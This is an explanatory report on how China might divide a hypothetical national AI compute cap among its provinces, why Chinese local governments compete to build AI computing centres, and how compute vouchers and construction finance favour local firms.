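# Chinese provinces and the division of a national AI compute quota

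## What would a national compute quota be, and where would provinces come in?

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of computer chips to carry out arithmetic. Companies that develop large AI models need vast amounts of it, first to train a model and then to run it for users, and they get it from thousands of specialized chips in data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, an overview from the AI policy research group GovAI, gives four reasons why a government that wants some control over AI might start with the chips. Large installations are easy to detect, their speed is easy to measure, and their supply chain relies on few companies. Their owners can also deny people access, which is much harder to do with data and algorithms.

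Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit computing power. If such an agreement set a limit for each country, called a national compute cap, China's government would have to decide how to divide the country's allowance. Each share would be a compute quota, which might be held by a company or a province. Chinese provinces and cities already compete, often with public money, to build data centers for AI.

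That competition is real, but the cap is hypothetical, since no government had agreed to one by early December 2026. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they made a much narrower agreement that humans should stay in charge of military decisions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

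### Units of a cap

A cap needs a unit, and the published proposals use several. Some count the total number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. Others measure speed in operations per second, which differs from a total as kilowatts differ from kilowatt-hours. Chinese officials report computing capacity as a speed, either in EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second) or in P, short for petaflops (1 P is a thousandth of an EFLOPS). Negotiators could also count chips or limit the size of a cluster, a set of chips with connections fast enough to work on one task. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which set no threshold in any unit.

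A Chinese province's role would depend largely on the unit used for the quota. Suppose a developer has its head office in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, and trains its models on chips in Inner Mongolia. A limit on operations per training run would bind the company wherever its chips were, and it is hard to see how Zhejiang or Inner Mongolia could hold a share of it. Their officials might help with inspections but would probably have no other role.

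The chips, however, sit in a building inside one province, with a land permit and a grid connection. A limit on the number of chips held, or on their combined speed, can therefore be totaled by province, and Beijing could set a ceiling for Inner Mongolia as easily as for the company. A limit on cluster size doesn't need to be divided, because it applies equally to every site.

### Published proposals

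Draft compute caps date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that would agree on computation limits with its member states, and these limits would then have legal force in each state. Custodians of the hardware would report their numbers to a national agency and to the international one, with no regional tier in the reporting chain.

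*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is far more detailed. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers regard AI much smarter than humans as a danger to human survival. The paper drafts a treaty, article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each state would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The ban would have covered the V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train it.

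The MIRI draft also has rules for hardware. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, chips made by the American company Nvidia, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their capacity is about 16 P in Chinese units, so a 100 P center would have about six times the threshold capacity. The coalition's executive council could also limit the yearly production of AI chips.

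None of this sets a national total. The articles on training, chips and verification oblige each state to control what happens within its jurisdiction, but Scher and colleagues don't limit how many chips a country may keep or say how to divide them among regions or firms. Private owners could keep their chips. The commentary on chips takes its examples of how a government might bind its own industry from the United States, where Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. The commentary gives no equivalent example for China.

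The draft's rules on registering and moving chips would still affect provinces. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of its larger clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, including domestic ones, and wait for approval. If the chips were in too many places to monitor, the coalition's technical body could require the state to consolidate them in fewer places. Owners of small clusters might then have to use their chips remotely, from another city or province. Under the draft, the state would decide which places lost hardware to others.

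Koopmanschap and Barten find a location register in seven of the eight proposals they examine. Most of these agreements would therefore produce data that could be tallied by province, whether or not anyone intended to divide a cap that way.

The best-known proposal of 2026 is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters. Its *AI 2040*, published in July, presents the recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that each side can audit. Existing companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue training models there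 under a capability ceiling that rises over time.

Plan A comes closer than the MIRI draft to a national compute cap. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the scenario as one in which countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year through cap-and-trade in compute. Under cap-and-trade, an authority fixes the total number of permits and lets holders buy and sell them. The actors in Astral Codex Ten's account are governments and companies, and it does not mention regional shares.

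*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also makes companies the only quota holders. It argues mathematically that a profit-seeking firm uses fewer computing operations under such a system than without one. The scheme is for firms in general and isn't based on a treaty, but it shows how a quota can work without a regional government between the regulator and the user.

These gaps are understandable. Treaties usually bind states and leave domestic implementation to them, and Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately set aside questions of sovereignty. The field is also young. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at the stage of concepts or early negotiation, and finds that they depend on techniques, such as meters inside the chips, that are not yet reliable enough. Since the proposals don't cover how China would divide a cap, the place to look for an answer is how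 China already governs computing power.

### Beijing, the provinces and three central agencies

In discussions of Chinese policy, "Beijing" usually means the center, which consists of the Communist Party leadership, the cabinet and the ministries. The mainland has 31 provincial-level units directly below the center: 22 provinces, five autonomous regions such as Inner Mongolia, and four very large cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing) that rank as provinces. Most of these units are divided into cities, which in China include a lot of countryside, and the cities are divided into districts and counties. A company that wants to build a data center may deal with officials at all of these levels.

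Three central bodies share responsibility for computing power, and their roles are not very clearly divided. One is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in the national computing network, while the NDRC would coordinate and give policy guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

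The National Data Administration (NDA), a bureau created under the NDRC in 2023, handles data infrastructure. Its head, Liu Liehong, says the agency's priorities include monitoring and dispatching computing resources across the country, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm. Dispatching here means sending work to wherever there is capacity. By the end of March 2026, a national platform for this purpose had connected about 72 percent of the country's AI computing capacity.

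The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates industry, including telecom carriers and electronics makers. According to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), all three bodies signed the January 2025 guidelines for national data infrastructure, and officials then projected investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years. None of the three bodies allocates shares of a fixed national total of computing power, because no such total exists.

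### Hub nodes and East Data, West Computing

The central government does steer where data centers are built. Its East Data, West Computing program, in force since 2022, directs them toward eight regions called hub nodes. The main reason is electricity. Demand for computing is highest in the rich cities of the east, while land, wind power and solar power are cheaper in the interior. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) presents Inner Mongolia as the model case, with green power at about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and a climate cold enough to cool the machines naturally for nearly ten months a year.

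The eight hubs do not correspond one-to-one with provinces. Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia each have their own hub. The Yangtze River Delta hub covers Shanghai and three provinces, the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub covers three provincial-level units, and the Chengdu-Chongqing hub crosses a provincial border. The eighth hub is in the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. By CGTN's figures, the hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Seventeen provincial-level units belong to no hub. Xinjiang is one of them, though Xinhua names it alongside Inner Mongolia as a region that turns wind and solar power into computing for the east.

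### How much computing power there is to divide

Xinhua reports that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity in June 2026, 177 percent more than a year earlier. The total in March was 1,882 EFLOPS, so about 300 EFLOPS came into service in one quarter. "Intelligent computing" is the Chinese term for computing on AI chips, and a data center made up mainly of these chips is called an intelligent computing center.

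The figure measures computing speed, which depends on how the chips store numbers. CGTN gives the March total in FP16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. Xinhua doesn't name a format for the June total, which presumably continues the same series. Many AI chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a province could roughly double its reported capacity by using the shorter format. Scher and colleagues guard against this with a second measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits.

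If the 2,185 EFLOPS figure refers to FP16, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. At half its nominal speed, that much hardware would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that the MIRI draft would allow for a training run, in roughly fifteen minutes. Nobody could use every AI chip in China for one run, but the calculation shows that a limit on training runs does little to limit total capacity. A country could obey the strictest rule about runs and still add chips as fast as its provinces could house them.

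The total includes idle chips and doesn't show who uses the others. Xinhua reports that more overseas developers now train models in China or rent computing there. Negotiators of a national compute cap would have to choose between counting the chips on Chinese soil and counting the computing that Chinese companies use, at home or elsewhere. Counting chips by location would give provinces an obvious role in the scheme, while counting by user would suggest dividing the quota among firms instead.

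### Routes from Beijing to the user

If a cap came into force, Beijing could allocate compute through the provinces. It would give each provincial-level unit a share, and the provincial government would divide that share among the companies, universities and data centers on its territory, perhaps through its cities. The main alternative is for a central ministry to give each company its quota directly.

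Under direct allocation, the developer from Hangzhou would deal with one ministry, and the quota would not stop it from putting its chips wherever power was cheapest. Under allocation through provinces, it would need part of Inner Mongolia's share to put them there, and would compete for it with companies that employ people and pay taxes in the province. Beijing could avoid that by counting the computing against the quota of the user's home province, but then Zhejiang would use its quota on machines that its own officials could not inspect.

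Mixtures seem at least as likely as either pure form. Beijing might give the largest AI developers their own quotas and leave the remainder to the provinces. It might give quotas to firms and let provinces decide where those firms could install their chips. Hub nodes could hold quotas in place of provinces, although Sichuan and Chongqing, for instance, share a hub and would have to agree on how to split its quota. The choice would depend largely on how small a user the cap covered. A ministry can negotiate with twenty AI companies, but it could hardly judge the needs of every hospital, university and county data center that owned more than 16 H100s' worth of chips.

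## Why do so many provinces and cities build AI computing centers?

Even small Chinese towns now compete for AI data centers. In July 2026 officials in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, announced a plan to spend 100 billion yuan (US$14.7 billion) on a data and computing park in Shatian, one of its coastal towns. Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that the park would cover 9,000 acres of a barren island by 2030. American towns often fight such projects, but Chinese officials have several reasons to court them, all of which apply today, without any international cap on compute.

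### Promotion contests

Party superiors appoint Chinese mayors and governors, who don't have to win competitive elections, and many economists think this gives them a strong reason to pursue growth. Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China’s Reforms and Development*, describes a tournament in which provinces, cities and counties compete for rank and the officials with the best results win promotion. He argues that this works because Chinese regions have similar economies, so a governor with poor results can't blame bad luck if similar provinces prospered. Each Soviet ministry ran a different industry, so a minister could blame poor results on conditions in his own.

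The best-known evidence is in *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005). The study followed 254 provincial party secretaries and governors from 1979 to 1995 and recorded whether each was promoted, stayed at the same rank or left office. Leaders whose provinces grew one standard deviation faster than average were about a third more likely than usual to be promoted. If the usual chance was 10 percent, theirs would be about 13 percent. Slow growth raised the risk of losing office by a similar proportion.

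Xu concedes that cause and effect could run the other way, since the party might send people it has already picked for high office to provinces that are growing fast anyway. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because leaders also gained from outdoing their immediate predecessors.

Later researchers have been much less convinced that economic growth helps officials win promotion. Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, compiled career data on all provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020. They found no significant link between growth and promotion over the whole period or under any of the four top leaders since Mao. A history of working with the top leader did help, adding about 7 percentage points to an official's yearly chance of promotion, which averaged about 10 percent. The gain was about 17 points when they compared the same officials with and without such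 a tie as the top leadership changed. They also dispute that the party promotes officials on a growth score, because growth carries little weight in officials' ratings and the party handles ratings and promotions separately.

Most officials who push for computing centers work below the provincial level, where the evidence that growth leads to promotion is also weak. Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, found no correlation between growth and promotion among city leaders. He reanalyzed the main studies that had reported one and concluded that their results came from data errors or depended on particular statistical modeling choices. He did find a correlation among county leaders, but he doesn't consider it strong evidence that promotion contests produce growth.

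We therefore can't assume that a successful computing center gets a mayor promoted, though many mayors may believe it does. They may also gain from a center that merely looks successful. According to *The Limits of Meritocracy*, mayors who reported good results on the one-child policy were more likely to be promoted, but a performance measure they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. Computing capacity is a convenient number to report to superiors because it is large, grows quickly, and includes unused chips.

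### Tax revenue and growth figures

Officials might also pursue growth because their governments need the money, an explanation Wiebe mentions without taking a position on it. In 1994 Beijing changed the tax system in its own favor, and by Xu's figures the local share of national tax revenue fell from 70 percent to 40 percent. Local governments still did most of the public spending, so they needed new sources of income.

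A data center is not an especially good source of tax revenue for provinces and cities. The central government takes half of the value-added tax (VAT) on the computing it sells and 60 percent of the corporate income tax on its profits. Provinces and cities divide the rest, and they also keep the annual taxes on buildings and urban land.

The VAT can take years to arrive because a company deducts the tax it paid on its equipment. At standard rates, 100 yuan of servers carries 13 yuan of VAT, while 100 yuan of computing services carries only 6. A center would have to sell services worth more than twice the price of its servers before it owed any VAT. Income tax depends on profits, which the center may never make. The manager of one company owned by a local government told reporters from the magazine Outlook Weekly that the company's center covered its running costs but not the depreciation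 of its equipment. Their article, *害怕被落下就盲目跟风、需求不大也要上?* (Wang, Zhu and Lu, 2026), is about local governments that follow the trend for fear of being left behind.

A computing center employs far fewer people than a car factory that costs the same to build. Most of the investment goes to chips and other equipment, which usually come from elsewhere. Electricity can account for more than half of operating costs, according to Xinhua's *AI token boom gives new value to northwest China's computing hub* (2026), and the rest has to cover maintenance and network charges as well as wages.

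Data centers look better in growth statistics. A center's full cost counts as fixed-asset investment where it is built, even if the chips came from another province. Gross domestic product (GDP) doesn't subtract depreciation, so the rapid aging of AI chips doesn't reduce a city's output figures. An official who expects to change posts in a few years gets the investment figure early and may never have to deal with the old chips.

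Local governments also hope that computing will attract other companies. The state-firm manager told Wang and colleagues that helping the government attract them was one of his center's main tasks. His firm was given the job because the government wanted to offer computing at lower prices than private operators would accept. Beijing has probably strengthened this motive by restricting cash subsidies and tax breaks. Trivium China's *Keeping up with the provinces* (2026) found that local governments now compete more on infrastructure and, in several regions, on cheap renewable power.

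Evidence is mixed on whether companies respond. One software company from Jiangsu set up a joint venture in Shanghai because the city offered computing subsidies and helped it find a partner. But an executive whose chip-design software company had moved its head office from Suzhou to Shanghai told Wang and colleagues that local industry and the chance to test products mattered more than computing policy. Wang and colleagues heard similar views from many others.

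### Surplus wind and solar power

The economic argument is stronger in the northwest, which has a great deal of wind and sun but relatively few large electricity users. When the grid can't carry all the power away, operators have to turn off some turbines and panels. Long-distance lines help, including one from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing, but much of the benefit then goes to the factories and offices at the other end. A data center uses the power where it is generated and sends its results out by optical fiber.

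Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) reports that green power in Xinjiang costs about a third of what coastal industry pays for electricity. A computing company in Hami has operating costs more than 40 percent below those in the east. These lower costs give customers a commercial reason to use the region, separate from officials' career incentives.

Some computing work cannot move west. Data take about 50 milliseconds to travel between Hami and Chongqing, too long for self-driving cars or remote medicine, which need delays under 30 milliseconds. The head of a local digital development bureau also told Xinhua that Hami had the machines but lacked skilled staff to run them. Cheap power can explain a boom in Xinjiang, Gansu or Inner Mongolia, but it hardly explains one in Zhejiang or Guangdong.

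### Copying Beijing and the neighbors

Trivium China found that all 31 provincial-level governments named AI as a priority in the five-year plans they released by June 2026, less than a year after Xi Jinping had publicly questioned whether every province needed to pursue AI and computing power. Thirty of the plans also name the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other low-flying aircraft), 28 name semiconductors and 27 name robotics. The lists had not been so alike in decades. A province can make AI a priority without building data centers, but Inner Mongolia and Guizhou both advertise themselves as places for computing.

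Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, studied how such similarities arise. They collected 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and used large language models to pick out about 770,000 that set industrial policy and identify the industries each one targeted. Central agencies issued only 13 percent of these policies, while provinces issued 45 percent and cities 39 percent, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

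Fang and colleagues then checked whether each city had targeted the same industries as its province and the central government. Cities followed their provinces more closely than they followed Beijing, usually within the same year. The copying was stronger in poorer cities and in provinces where more cities were competing. It was weaker where city leaders had personal ties to officials above them. This fits well with Su and Tao's findings on promotion. An official with a powerful former colleague can set his own priorities, while one without such a patron may adopt Beijing's to show loyalty, whether or not the policy produces growth.

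The central government's influence has also increased. After accounting for the influence of the provinces, Fang and colleagues found little sign that cities followed Beijing's choice of industries before 2013. After that year, as Xi's government centralized power, the link between Beijing's choices and those of cities became clearly positive. Mayors and party secretaries also spread policies when they moved between cities, since they tended to support industries that their previous city had supported.

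Fang and colleagues found that cities that were late to copy others in backing an industry attracted less new capital per firm than cities that backed it early. Companies in the later cities also gained less revenue and profit from the policy, and some ended up worse off. The researchers suggest that too many companies had entered the industry by then, or that the later cities chose industries that didn't suit them. They describe these results as correlations, and cities with weak economies may simply have started late. The data end in 2022, before most of the AI building boom, so they show how local governments usually behave rather than what happened with computing centers.

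The Outlook Weekly reporting describes the same behavior in computing. Officials in the Yangtze River Delta told Wang and colleagues that they knew they ought to build according to local needs, but were afraid of missing an opportunity or falling behind as nearby cities kept raising subsidies and building more capacity. One manufacturing city with little demand for computing copied its neighbors' compute vouchers, which pay part of a firm's bill for rented computing, and then could not give them all away. Another place built a large center although local demand was less than a third of its capacity. The article doesn't name these places or say how common such cases are.

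### A ticket to the national network

Some local state firms are building ahead of demand for a more strategic reason. In July 2026 they told the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, that they were building now to hold an "admission ticket" to future scheduling through the national dispatching system. That system already reached most of the country's AI computing capacity.

If that system becomes the main way to get work, a firm with machines already connected could be in a good position, and one that waited might find the market full. An idle center can therefore look like a reasonable investment. It is still risky, because a connection doesn't guarantee customers. A scheduler that selects for the lowest price would tend to send work to the northwest, so an expensive center on the coast could be connected and remain half empty.

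The same reasoning could apply to a national compute cap if officials expected Beijing to base future quotas on existing capacity. For now, provinces and cities are competing for work from the national network.

### Qingyang and Jiashan

Two places at opposite ends of the country show how these motives combine. Qingyang, a city in the poor northwestern province of Gansu, used to be known for oil, gas and coal. It now hosts the data center cluster of the Gansu hub in the East Data, West Computing program. A local project supplies the city's computing park with wind and solar power, and Xinhua reports that users will pay no more than 0.4 yuan (about 6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Industrial land is also cheap, at 200,000 yuan per mu (about 3 million yuan per hectare).

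Qingyang's computing capacity has grown very fast. Hu and Ma (2026) report in *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* that it passed 100,000 P at the end of 2025, and that in January the provincial government set a target of more than 150,000 P for 2026. By late April the park already had 142,000 P, about 7.5 percent of the national total reported for March if both figures use the same number format. Another 13 data centers were under construction in January.

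The benefit to the rest of the local economy is harder to judge. Local authorities told Xinhua that Qingyang had more than 500 AI-related firms by 2025, with revenue of $1.28 billion. One planned cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips will cost 36.6 billion yuan ($5.3 billion), about four times that revenue. The number of firms also doesn't measure how many people work in Qingyang. An official elsewhere told Wang and colleagues that some companies open local branches just for the subsidies, and it is hard to tell which will contribute anything. Qingyang has some new manufacturing, including a factory for charging and energy-storage equipment with output of 590 million yuan by the end of 2025. It is too early to say whether the data centers will bring much more.

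Jiashan is a county in Zhejiang, next to Shanghai. It has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data center with a capacity of 15,000 P, which will double on completion, Chen reports. Even then it would have only about a fifth of Qingyang's April capacity. Jiashan's main advantage is its location, because companies that build AI models for a particular industry tend to prefer computing with short delays, and many potential customers are in Shanghai.

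But the need for short delays doesn't fully explain this project. The center is meant for training AI models and for research on molecules and drugs. A training run can last for weeks, so a delay of a few milliseconds makes no difference, and data travel between Qingyang and Shanghai in under 15 milliseconds anyway. On electricity costs alone, much of this work would probably belong in the west.

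The local benefits look more persuasive. Jiashan gets a large investment, something to offer companies that might move out of Shanghai, and prestige. Local officials told Zhejiang media that the center would process data faster than traditional American supercomputers. The comparison is misleading because scientists usually rate supercomputers on 64-bit arithmetic, while AI centers report their speed on arithmetic that uses far fewer bits.

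Jiashan also fits the national plan. When the central government approved the Yangtze River Delta hub in 2022, it included the county in one of the areas where data centers were supposed to gather. Officials in both places can therefore say that they are carrying out Beijing's policy.

### The case for competition

The most obvious advantage of all this building is speed. By March 2026 AI models in China were processing more than 140 trillion tokens (the small units of text or other data that models work with) a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. When demand grows this fast, a center that looks too big when officials approve it may be full by the time it opens. A ministry that had to approve every project would allow fewer oversized centers, but it would probably also leave users short of computing power.

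Local governments can also try things that Beijing would not. Xu argues that almost all of China's successful economic reforms since the late 1970s began as local experiments. Local officials knew more about conditions on the ground, and a failure in one region did little damage elsewhere. Fang and colleagues found that cities were also the first to use many new industrial policy tools, such as government investment funds, and that provinces and central agencies adopted them later.

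Computing centers give Chinese chipmakers somewhere to prove their products. During the 2026 New Year holiday, a large cluster in Qingyang using chips from the Chinese company Enflame handled billions of image requests for the photo app Meitu. A new chipmaker has more chances to find a first customer when there are many local buyers than when one national agency buys everything.

Competition lowers prices too. People in the industry told Wang and colleagues that subsidized public computing can make it cheaper to start an AI company. Taxpayers cover part of the discount, so the country saves less than the customer does. Still, a small company with a good idea may get computing power it could not otherwise afford.

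These arguments are strongest for the first places to try something. The thirtieth city to build a similar center adds capacity and may lower prices a little further, but it is unlikely to discover much. Fang and colleagues found that late adopters relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land, and paid less attention to local strengths. The experiments are worth their cost only if some cities try something different and those whose centers stay empty stop building.

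## How do local governments pay for computing power and favor local firms?

Chinese local governments pay part of the bill when companies rent AI chips, mainly through compute vouchers, and help finance the computing centers that own the chips. The vouchers cost much less than the financing, but their detailed public rules are the best guide to how officials decide who deserves computing power and who may sell it.

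### How Shenzhen's voucher works

Shenzhen, the technology center next to Hong Kong, runs one of the more generous schemes. Its Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局, 2025) gives vouchers to companies, universities and research institutes that rent AI computing to train large models or test the results. The vouchers don't cover computing used to run a finished product for customers.

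An applicant must be a legal entity operating in Shenzhen and must spend at least 500,000 yuan (about $73,000) a year on this computing. It must also prove that the project leader and two main team members work full-time in the city. A company with an office in Shenzhen but its engineers in Wuhan would struggle to meet that condition.

The voucher covers up to half of a rental contract, or 60 percent for a company less than a year old. No user can receive more than 10 million yuan a year, so an established company reaches the limit with a bill of 20 million. Because the bureau's research budget limits the total, an eligible applicant may get nothing.

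The company signs a contract with a supplier on the bureau's list, then applies online during a one-month window. Officials check the documents, commission a verification of the application, publish the proposed recipients for comment and issue the vouchers. They allow 60 working days for these steps.

To join the list, a supplier must be a Shenzhen company or the Shenzhen branch of a larger outside institution. The bureau also asks for a telecom license from MIIT, software that logs how much computing each customer uses, and at least 300 petaflops of FP16 capacity, equivalent to roughly 300 Nvidia H100s. It doesn't cap the number of suppliers. Suppliers need "a basis" for serving customers in Shenzhen, but the conditions don't expressly require the chips to be in the city.

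The city pays the supplier only after the computing has been provided, so the supplier finances the discount until then. For example, a company with a contract for 4 million yuan and a voucher for 2 million pays the other 2 million itself. To collect the city's share, the supplier sends the bureau the invoice, proof of the customer's bank transfer, service records and evidence of what the training produced. The bureau's redemption guide of March 2026 limits the payment to half of the final bill, so if the customer used only 3 million yuan of computing, the supplier would get at most 1.5 million from the bureau.

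The supplier and customer cannot have ownership ties. Without that rule, a corporate group could rent computing power to itself and have the city pay half the bill. The bureau redeems each contract only once, and an unused voucher expires with the contract.

The bureau's 2024 guide capped the subsidy at 3 million yuan a year for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones. A year later the cap was 10 million for all companies. The bureau's 2026 checklist keeps the residence condition and recognizes a third batch of suppliers.

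### Generous and modest schemes

Wang and colleagues found that computing vouchers were capped at 10 million yuan in an unnamed southern city, probably Shenzhen, and at 1 million yuan in a northeastern provincial capital. Governments in good financial shape issue most of the vouchers.

Other published rules vary to a similar degree. The table includes rules from Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area (北京经济技术开发区, 2026), a business zone in the suburb of Yizhuang, and draft measures that Zhuhai published in March 2025. It also includes Jiangxi province's voucher rules of August 2026, measures from the Wenzhou city government's office (温州市人民政府办公室, 2025), and Qingdao's rules, as reported in China Information News (2026). The last column gives the yearly computing bill at which a user reaches the ceiling.

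| Scheme | Maximum share of the bill | Yearly ceiling per user (yuan) | Bill that reaches the ceiling (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yizhuang zone, Beijing | 30% | 20 million | 67 million |
| Shenzhen | 50% (60% for new firms) | 10 million | 20 million (17 million) |
| Zhuhai (draft) | 50% (60% for firms with officially registered AI services) | 10 million | 20 million (17 million) |
| Qingdao | 20% | 1 million (5 million for developers of large models) | 5 million (25 million) |
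| Jiangxi | 20% | 1 million | 5 million |
| Wenzhou | 30% for home-grown computing, 10% for other computing | 500,000 | 1.7 million (5 million) |

A high ceiling mostly helps heavy users. The Yizhuang zone sets aside 100 million yuan a year for vouchers, and five companies at the ceiling would use up all of it. Beijing's city government aimed a separate scheme even more clearly at large users. In 2025, applicants developing a large model or running a platform that offers models to other firms needed projects involving at least 80 million yuan of AI computing. The 2026 conditions still set a minimum of 20 million yuan in one of the four tracks.

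Jiangxi's scheme reaches much smaller users than Shenzhen's, though its payments look small. The minimum payment is 10,000 yuan a year, so at a rate of 20 percent a user qualifies with a bill of 50,000 yuan, a tenth of Shenzhen's minimum. But users can't be sure how much they will receive. They pay the whole bill first and claim the subsidy afterward, and the province reduces the percentage if approved claims exceed the year's budget. If claims were twice the budget, the rate might fall from 20 percent to about 10, and a company would learn this only after it had spent the money.

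Some companies can also combine subsidies from different levels of government. Wang and colleagues found subsidy rates of up to 50 percent in major cities of the Yangtze River Delta, and higher totals where a company could collect from two levels. Shanghai officially allows such combinations. Its economy and informatization commission (2025) announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that pay up to 30 percent of a bill, and district funds can raise the subsidy to 100 percent for up to a year. Shenzhen rejects a project only if other public funds already cover more than half of the contract. Read literally, this rule would let another government pay half of the contract and Shenzhen pay the rest.

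When a subsidy covers 100 percent of computing costs, the customer has little reason to look for a cheaper supplier or to stop a training run that isn't working. At 50 percent, the customer still pays half the cost of any waste.

In Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, spending on vouchers is small compared with planned spending on construction. Lian (廉, 2026), in an admiring article for China Information News, reports that the city set up a yearly fund of 128 million yuan for computing and AI, including 50 million for compute vouchers, 20 million for vouchers for using AI models, and 25 million for data projects. For 2026 the city also planned 90 major information technology projects with a total investment of 200 billion yuan, more than 1,500 times the yearly fund. It hopes to raise its computing capacity from 125,000 P to over 400,000 P by the end of the year. The vouchers are too small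 to pay for much of this capacity, but they may influence which companies use it.

### Money for construction

Provinces can raise some of the construction money with special-purpose bonds, which fund projects that should earn enough to repay the debt, such as toll roads or industrial parks. The central government limits how much each province may borrow this way, and most cities and counties have to borrow through their province. In December 2024 the central government added computing equipment to the fields where bond money can serve as a project's own capital.

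That change matters because banks want a borrower to put in some capital before they lend. If a center costs 1 billion yuan and the bank wants a fifth of that up front, 200 million yuan of bond money lets the center borrow the other 800 million. The bond remains government debt, so if the center attracts too few customers, the local government has to repay it from other funds. The officials who want the center usually also submit the forecast of its income.

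Local state firms own many of the computing centers. Some used to borrow mainly to build roads and prepare land for housing, and have needed new business since the property market slumped. Wen and Wang (2025), two credit analysts, attribute the firms' move into computing both to this need and to their role in supporting the local economy.

A computing center can lose money even if the firm running it pays all its bills on time. The state-firm manager who told Wang and colleagues that his center didn't earn back its depreciation added that the government subsidized only the users of computing. For example, a center with 500 million yuan of servers, written off over five years, would lose 100 million yuan a year on paper if its rental income covered only electricity, staff and maintenance. Because depreciation isn't a cash payment, the center could keep running until a loan fell due or the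 servers needed replacing. Meanwhile, it would be giving customers a discount that doesn't appear in the city's budget.

Cities also try to make borrowing cheaper. Hangzhou's AI support measures of July 2024 subsidize interest on loans for new computing projects that cost at least 50 million yuan and are part of the government's own plan. The city pays up to 1.5 percentage points, capped at half the interest and 10 million yuan a year per company. It also encourages banks to accept servers as collateral, although servers lose value quickly and a bank that seizes them may recover little. Other cities invest through industry funds. Hohhot has a 3 billion yuan fund, and Jiujiang, in Jiangxi, has invested 1.085 billion yuan of its 2 billion yuan fund, with electricity and computing infrastructure as priorities.

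Sometimes the builder or equipment supplier also covers the cost at first, and the owner repays it in installments, ideally out of the rent. Since 2019 China has banned this practice in projects that use government budget money, but a state firm's project without such money can fall outside the ban. The arrangement moves part of the risk to the builder or supplier, who may wait a long time for payment if the center stays empty.

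A project in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, shows how difficult it can be to recover the investment. The Economic Observer reported in July 2026 that the project would need 10.5 years to recover its cost from leasing alone, while accountants write off the servers in five. At that rate, leasing would cover just under half the cost by the time the servers are written off.

Servers can run longer than five years, and buildings and power equipment last longer still, so the comparison doesn't prove that the project will fail. But new chips do more work for the same electricity, which lowers the rent old ones can earn. If servers make up 60 percent of the original cost and the owner replaces them once at the same price, total spending rises to 160 percent of that cost. At the original rate of income, payback would take nearly 17 years. The project would need a second source of income,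 much higher rents or public money.

### Local suppliers and Chinese chips

Vouchers become a form of local protectionism when they steer customers toward suppliers in the same city or province. Restricting vouchers to local users is easier to defend. Shenzhen's taxpayers fund its scheme, so it understandably doesn't subsidize companies in Wuhan. The Yizhuang zone is stricter, requiring users to operate from fixed premises within its 225 square kilometers.

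Restrictions on suppliers affect competition more directly. If a supplier on the list charges 100 yuan, a Shenzhen customer with a voucher pays 50, so a supplier off the list has to charge less than 50 to win the contract. An unlisted supplier in western China whose lower costs let it charge 60 would still lose to a listed Shenzhen firm charging 100.

A supplier without a presence in Shenzhen could open a branch there and apply to join the list. Shenzhen's rules restrict companies from outside the city more than they restrict the use of chips in western China. They give suppliers a reason to open an office in Shenzhen, and perhaps to pay some tax there, even if the computing happens thousands of kilometers away.

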